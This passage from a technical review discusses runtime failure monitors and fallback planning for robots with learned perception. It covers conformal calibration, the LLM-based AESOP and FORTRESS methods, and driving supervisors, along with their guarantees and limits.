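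The other stops were unnecessary. Sinha and colleagues attribute them to the imperfect anomaly score, but the definition of a fault probably contributes too. An aircraft near the centre line with a position error of 2 m counts as having a fault, yet it may have plenty of runway on either side. The researchers suggest future work should tune monitors to detect only the faults that lead to failure.

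The text doesn't state $|\mathcal{A}|$, although the bound depends on it. It was probably between 20 and 40, because a useful monitor at 5% needs more than 19 faults, and about 33 of the 100 calibration runs would have had a disturbance, some too mild to cause a fault.

All 900 test runs seem to have used the same calibration data, so they show how one monitor performed but little about how performance varies with the calibration data. Measuring that variation requires repeated calibration. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes a quadcopter test that repeated the calibration 20 times, each time with 25 new unsafe trajectories. The error guarantee held on a test set of 500 trajectories. The method also used safe trajectories, which Algorithm 2 discards, and this reduced false alarms.

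Sinha and colleagues emphasise that calibration took orders of magnitude fewer samples than training. This depends on whether a sample is a run or a single image, since the supervisor has to know the true state at every step. If each run lasted 40 seconds, with one step per second, the 100 runs would contain 4,000 images with known positions. That is a tenth of the training set, which would still be a considerable saving. The guarantee also depends only on the number of recorded faults, not on the size of the network, whereas retraining on bad weather would come with no guarantee.

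### Failures that nobody recorded

The method is meant for failures that nobody anticipated, yet calibration needs examples of the failures the robot will meet. In the taxiing test, the same seven disturbances appear in the calibration runs and the test runs. If the aircraft met smoke from a grass fire, its score at the first fault might be lower than any in the recorded set. The shift term can be as large as 1, in which case the bound provides no guarantee.

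Sinha and colleagues describe a narrower use, in which engineers take a trained system into a setting they know differs from the training data and run a few trials first. Their example is an aircraft that learned from images of American runways and is about to operate in Europe. They concede that tightly bounding the shift term requires further assumptions. Luo and colleagues add that engineers can recalibrate when conditions change, since most of their experiments needed only about 50 unsafe examples.

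This is a good answer for anticipated changes, but for unforeseen ones the designer has to assume how common they are. If they make up at most 5% of faults, and the rest resemble the recorded ones, the shift term is at most 0.05 and a 10% bound becomes 15%. But calibration data can't justify that 5%. A new kind of failure may well set off the alarm anyway, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

Some later monitors are calibrated on successful runs, so they don't need recorded failures. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) describes one for robot manipulation tasks. Its calibration limits the share of successful runs that trigger a false alarm, but it gives no bound on missed failures, which a safety proof needs. The limit on false alarms holds only approximately for tasks that were not in the calibration data.

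### Restricting every action instead

Conformal prediction can also restrict a controller's actions directly, without an alarm. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built a shield for a taxiing aircraft, represented in a simulator by a small wheeled robot. They divided the robot's position and heading into 15 states. At each step the perception system outputs a set of possible states, calibrated to contain the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. The robot may go straight, left or right only if the shield rates that action as safe for every state in the set.

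This calibration needs ordinary images with known positions rather than recorded faults. The images must resemble those the robot sees in operation, so a shield calibrated in clear weather has no guarantee in rain. The chosen probability also applies to each step separately. If errors at different steps were independent, a 95% set would contain the true state at every step of a 30-step run only about one time in five. One such error need not cause an accident, but the guarantee for a whole run is much weaker than 95%.

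Raising the probability to 99% or 99.5% made failures rarer but the sets larger, so the robot more often got "stuck" with no permitted action. Scarbro and colleagues leave safety guarantees for imperfect perception to future work, partly because the shield changes which states the robot visits, so the calibration data no longer match those states. They also leave open what a stuck robot should do, and mention stopping or alerting a human operator as options. A robot under fallback-safe MPC already has a plan for that situation, though it needs an exact fallback measurement to carry it out.

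## After the alarm: choosing a fallback and resuming the task

Suppose the delivery drone's alarm sounds and the drone lands in a field, as planned. Under the 2023 method, engineers pick the field before the flight, so the planner cannot account for people sitting in it that day. The drone also stays there for the rest of the run, even if the alarm was false or the fog that caused it has lifted.

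### A fast alarm and a slower answer

Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) addressed the choice of fallback in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*. After each alarm, their method, AESOP, queries a large language model about whether the robot should carry on or, if not, which recovery set it should head for. AESOP covers dangers beyond perception faults. For example, burning debris may make a landing pad unsafe even when a drone has located the pad to the centimetre, and no bound on the estimation error captures that danger.

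Large language models are too slow to run at every step, so a smaller model watches for anything unusual. An object detector turns each camera image into a short text, and the small model turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings. The robot carries a store of embeddings $e_1,\dots,e_N$ from earlier, trouble-free operation. For a new embedding $e$, the simplest anomaly score is

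$$s(e) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e}{\lVert e_i\rVert\,\lVert e\rVert},$$

which is high when nothing in the store resembles the new scene. In most of the experiments the alarm sounds when the score exceeds the 95th percentile of the stored scenes' own scores. The researchers compute each of those with the scene itself left out, since it would otherwise match itself perfectly.

An alarm triggers a query to the larger model. The prompt describes the robot, its task, the objects in view and the available recovery sets. The answer is either to continue or to go to one of those sets.

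While the robot waits it keeps moving, and a landing site within reach at the alarm may be out of reach a second later. The planner therefore assumes that the answer takes at most $K$ steps. At every step it computes a nominal plan $u$ and, for each recovery set $i$ on offer, a plan $u^{(i)}$ that reaches the set within the planning horizon. For every pair $i$ and $j$, the plans must satisfy

$$u_0 = u^{(i)}_0, \qquad u^{(i)}_k = u^{(j)}_k \quad \text{for } k = 0,\dots,K.$$

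The left-hand equation expresses the shared first input of the 2023 method. The right-hand one keeps all the recovery plans identical until the answer is due, when they branch. After an alarm, the robot makes only moves that keep every offered set reachable, so it usually slows down. If the answer is to continue, it speeds up again.

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the planner finds a solution at the first step, the robot always stays within its limits. They also prove that the robot reaches the recovery set the model chooses within $T+1$ steps of the alarm, where $T$ is the planning horizon. The proof guarantees only that at least one recovery set is reachable during normal flight, so the model may have little to choose from. The proof also doesn't show that the model chooses well.

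### Five hundred simulated flights

The researchers compared three controllers in 500 simulated quadrotor flights. In each flight, a dangerous anomaly appeared at a random moment between 1 and 4 seconds. The landing regions were two grass fields, a rooftop and a car park. The planner planned 4 seconds ahead and allowed 1.5 seconds for the language model's answer. A flight counted as a success if the drone reached the region the language model had chosen.

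A naive MPC, which looked for a recovery path only after the answer arrived, succeeded in 15% of flights. The 2023 method succeeded in 23%, and AESOP in 100%.

One published flight shows how the 2023 method failed. When the alarm sounded, the drone had valid plans for landing on the grass. It kept flying towards its goal while the model computed its answer, and the planner replaced those plans with new ones for the roof and the car park, about 5 m beyond the grass. By the time the model selected the grass, the drone could no longer reach it and crash-landed on unsafe ground.

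The 23% is not a fair measure of how safe the original 2023 method is, because the controller in this comparison ignores the alarm until the model answers. The original method carries out its fallback as soon as the alarm sounds, while the plan is still valid, so under its own assumptions it would have landed in one of the four regions, though perhaps not the one the model would have chosen. The comparison does show that having a valid fallback at every step isn't enough if the robot needs time to choose between several. AESOP's perfect score largely follows from its theorem, because the simulation assumes that every answer arrives in time.

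Waiting also limits which landing regions the drone can choose between. Its top speed was 1.5 m/s along each axis, and after the shared 1.5 seconds it had about 2.5 seconds left, enough to cover 3.75 m. It could not keep two regions available if they were more than about 7.5 m apart along one axis. With a slower language model, the regions would have to be closer together or the horizon longer.

### How long the answer takes and how good it is

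On a real quadrotor, the delay was longer than in the simulation. Sinha and colleagues sent 500 test queries to GPT-3.5 Turbo, which took 3.1 seconds on average, and set the limit at 4.3 seconds, the 95th percentile. GPT-4 took almost 19 seconds when it wrote out its reasoning. The fast detector took about 0.05 seconds on the drone's own computer.

The drone had to land on a red box, with a blue box and a hovering zone as fallbacks. When another drone occupied the red box, it diverted to the blue one, and when drones occupied both, it went to the hovering zone. An unfamiliar keyboard on the floor set off the alarm, so the drone slowed down, received the answer to continue and landed on the red box. These demonstrations don't measure reliability. No answer was late, but a 95th-percentile time limit means that about one in twenty would be, and the theorem doesn't cover those. The researchers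 leave the handling of late answers to future work. Choosing a recovery set by default would seem to work, since every set offered is still reachable when the time runs out.

The accuracy figures from 2024 are now mostly of historical interest. Given text descriptions of unusual scenes for an air taxi, GPT-4 with written-out reasoning correctly classified 90% of them by whether the aircraft needed a fallback, but missed 11% of the dangerous ones. Llama 2, a small open model, was right 52% of the time.

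*AutoAgent0* (2026), which describes a supervisor for learned driving models, reports newer figures. In its tests, a language model had to choose a manoeuvre to get a simulated car out of trouble, and a recovery succeeded if normal driving then went well for five seconds. The success rate was 64.6% with Qwen3.5-9B, 67.4% with Opus 5 and 71.0% with GPT-6 Astra. These rates can't be compared directly with the 90%, because choosing a workable manoeuvre is harder than labelling a scene as dangerous.

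The delays are easier to compare. The median answer took 8.9 seconds with Qwen, 4.7 with Opus and 4.4 with Astra. A car at 50 km/h would travel about 60 m in 4.4 seconds. In the driving tests, the simulator paused while the model worked on a recovery, so the results don't show that the car would be safe during a real delay of that length. AESOP's planning for a late answer therefore addresses a problem that still exists.

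### What AESOP gives up

AESOP can choose between fallbacks, but unlike the 2023 method, it leaves disturbances out of its model of the robot's motion and assumes that its planner knows the robot's true state at each step. In the laboratory flights, both assumptions failed near the blue box. Air rebounding from the surface lifted the drone, an effect missing from the motion model, and the motion-capture cameras that supplied the drone's position had a blind spot there. The drone jumped upwards slightly before it landed.

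The problem is more serious if the alarm sounds because the robot's vision has failed. AESOP replans at every step while it waits, using the current state, which the robot no longer knows. The 2023 fallback needs only the fallback measurement. To combine the two, an engineer would have to use that measurement alone to compute reachable sets for the shared part of the recovery plans and for every branch after it. These sets grow with each step, so a wait of several seconds could leave no valid plan.

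AESOP's alarm threshold also comes with a weaker guarantee. It is set from trouble-free scenes, which limits false alarms to about 5% in familiar conditions but does not limit missed dangers. The 2023 conformal method limits missed faults, but it needs recorded faults, and AESOP is meant for events so rare that nobody has recorded them. Sinha and colleagues mention conformal prediction as a possible extension, but a calibrated alarm would still not guard against the language model's later mistakes, such as telling the robot to continue towards a burning pad.

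### Finding a landing site that nobody specified

AESOP still chooses from recovery sets that engineers defined in advance. *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) introduced FORTRESS, a method that removes this restriction. The engineer supplies only a general strategy in words, such as landing on an empty flat roof.

FORTRESS does its slow work before any alarm. Periodically during normal flight, a model that processes both images and text marks suitable roofs in the camera image. The drone uses depth measurements to convert the marked pixels into 3D positions, which it stores. Another model lists general kinds of danger for the surroundings, such as "Near Human" or "High Temperature".

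To find the places to avoid, FORTRESS compares embeddings of the objects at each place with those of the listed dangers. The distance between a description $\omega$ and a danger $\phi$ is

$$d(\omega,\phi) = 1 - \cos(e_\omega, e_\phi).$$

A place is off limits if this distance is below a threshold $\Delta_\phi$, which the engineers set so that nearly all descriptions from earlier safe operation are farther away. With this rule, a four-legged robot on a building site could pass a person or a ladder but had to avoid a person on a ladder, although its safe data contained no such accident.

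When the alarm sounds, the drone loads the stored positions and plans a path to one of them around the forbidden places. If it finds no safe path, it tries another goal or strategy. On the drone's hardware, checking the safety of a place took 0.011 seconds and planning took 1.28 seconds on average, while finding the landing sites beforehand took almost 6 seconds.

In a simulated city, FORTRESS produced safe plans in more than 90% of cases. According to Ganai and colleagues, it failed only when something dangerous occupied every roof. On a real drone, it chose a roof garden and avoided roofs with a fire, building work and parked vehicles. The evidence that it can detect danger is more mixed. On data from the four-legged robot, its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on dangerous and safe scenes, was 90% with one embedding model but 66% and 73% with two others. Asking OpenAI's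 o3-mini whether each scene was safe gave 87% but took about three seconds per scene. The embedding model that did best on road scenes did worst on the four-legged robot's data, so an engineer would need test data from the robot's own surroundings to choose one.

FORTRESS also lacks the central feature of the 2023 method, a restriction on normal flight, so nothing ensures that a safe roof is within reach when the alarm sounds. The comparison controller in the 2023 road-crossing simulation had the same weakness. FORTRESS has a proof too, but the proof applies only once the planner has found a path, and it assumes that the detected dangers are correct.

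Ganai and colleagues also note that people still write the strategies, the goals don't move, and the forbidden zones have a fixed radius and don't account for wind. They restrict the method to preventing failures and leave the case of a robot that is already failing for later work. FORTRESS has to recognise objects after the alarm, so it suits a drone whose working camera shows something strange, but doesn't help one whose camera has stopped giving usable images.

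### Going back to work

AESOP lets the robot resume its task only if the language model classifies the anomaly as harmless. Once the robot heads for a recovery set, the algorithm keeps it there, as the 2023 method does.

The 2023 conformal guarantee covers only the first fault in a run. A robot that resumes its task may meet another, and the calibration data contain no second faults. Even if the chance of missing each fault were at most 10%, a run with three faults could have up to a 30% chance of at least one miss. A low anomaly score doesn't prove that the robot's vision has recovered, because calibration limits only how often a fault passes without an alarm. The chance that the estimate is good when there is no alarm also depends on how common faults are, and they are probably common just after one has occurred.

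The supervisor in *AutoAgent0* decides whether to resume by checking the proposed plan. A separate set of sensors and detectors builds a picture of the scene, and fixed rules score each path the driving model proposes. If no path passes, a language model picks a recovery manoeuvre, such as reversing or going round an obstacle, and the same rules check it. When the manoeuvre ends, the driving model proposes paths again, and normal driving resumes as soon as one passes.

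With the driving model SparseDriveV2, the full system raised the share of completed routes from 63.4% to 83.4% and cut collisions from 0.445 to 0.145 per route. A version that could only brake when no path passed had 0.050 collisions per route but completed 74.0% of routes. Getting the car moving again therefore led to nearly three times as many collisions as only braking, though both versions collided far less often than the driving model alone.

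The check's standard is also modest. A predicted collision within the next second or two rules a path out, but otherwise the score averages several qualities. A path that comes too close in time to another vehicle can still score 0.58 if everything else is perfect, which is above the pass mark of 0.43. The check depends on perception too, and completed routes rose to 90.3% when the simulator's true object positions replaced the detectors' output.

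The same researchers adapted AESOP to their driving test, where it completed 48.8% of routes, compared with 63.8% for the driving model alone. They suggest that AESOP intervened too often and blocked progress. This version could recover only by going to a place to stop, and adding the researchers' own manoeuvres raised the completion rate to 61.3%. The result comes from a competitor's adaptation with one run per route, but it fits the general pattern that a robot with few ways to recover gets stuck.

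*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (Zhong, Liu and Wang, 2026) puts the fallbacks in a fixed order. When no proposed action passes the safety check, the robot makes a certified stop. It can then back up to a recent state where some actions were permitted, search again with more candidate actions, or call a human operator. As written, the robot tries each option until one succeeds. Since the stop always succeeds, the later options are presumably for restarting the task afterward.

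This order suits a wheeled robot in a warehouse better than a drone in the air. The certified stop also assumes a cautious model of the robot and a reliable map of the free space around it, but a failure of learned vision could make that map wrong. Because a robot that stops constantly is safe but useless, Zhong and colleagues insist that developers report the fallback rate alongside the collision rate.

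### Correcting the estimate instead

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) try to keep the robot working by correcting its perception. They use recorded data to train a network that gives a range of possible true states for each reading, and the controller acts on the riskiest state in that range. If the camera puts the car ahead at 30 m but the true distance could be anything from 18 to 35 m, the controller brakes as if it were 18 m.

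In simulated driving in varied weather, the correction kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios that had been unsafe without it. Journeys in the corrected scenarios took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to ranges that did not contain the true state.

The method assumes a controller that would be safe with perfect perception, and it relies on experts to name the conditions that matter, such as rain or fog. It therefore has the same difficulty with unforeseen conditions as the 2023 calibration, but no separate fallback if the range is wrong. It also needs a clear ranking of risk, as when following a car, where closer is always worse. A drone between two buildings moves towards one wall as it moves away from the other, so the range may contain no single position that is safe to plan for.

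### Learning from the failure

In the abstract of his May 2026 talk at Stanford University, Sinha organises his work around detecting that a system is unreliable, intervening safely, and using the experience to improve the system. He emphasises the common-sense reasoning of language models for detection and the combination of fast and slow reasoning for intervention. The newest part of this work traces a robot's successes and failures to individual training examples, so that engineers can remove harmful data or add what is missing.

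This complements the fallback, which has to protect the robot until someone has found and fixed the cause. It also affects the alarm, because a retrained vision network fails in different situations. The old fault scores may no longer represent its faults, so the engineers would have to record new ones before relying on the 2023 bound again.
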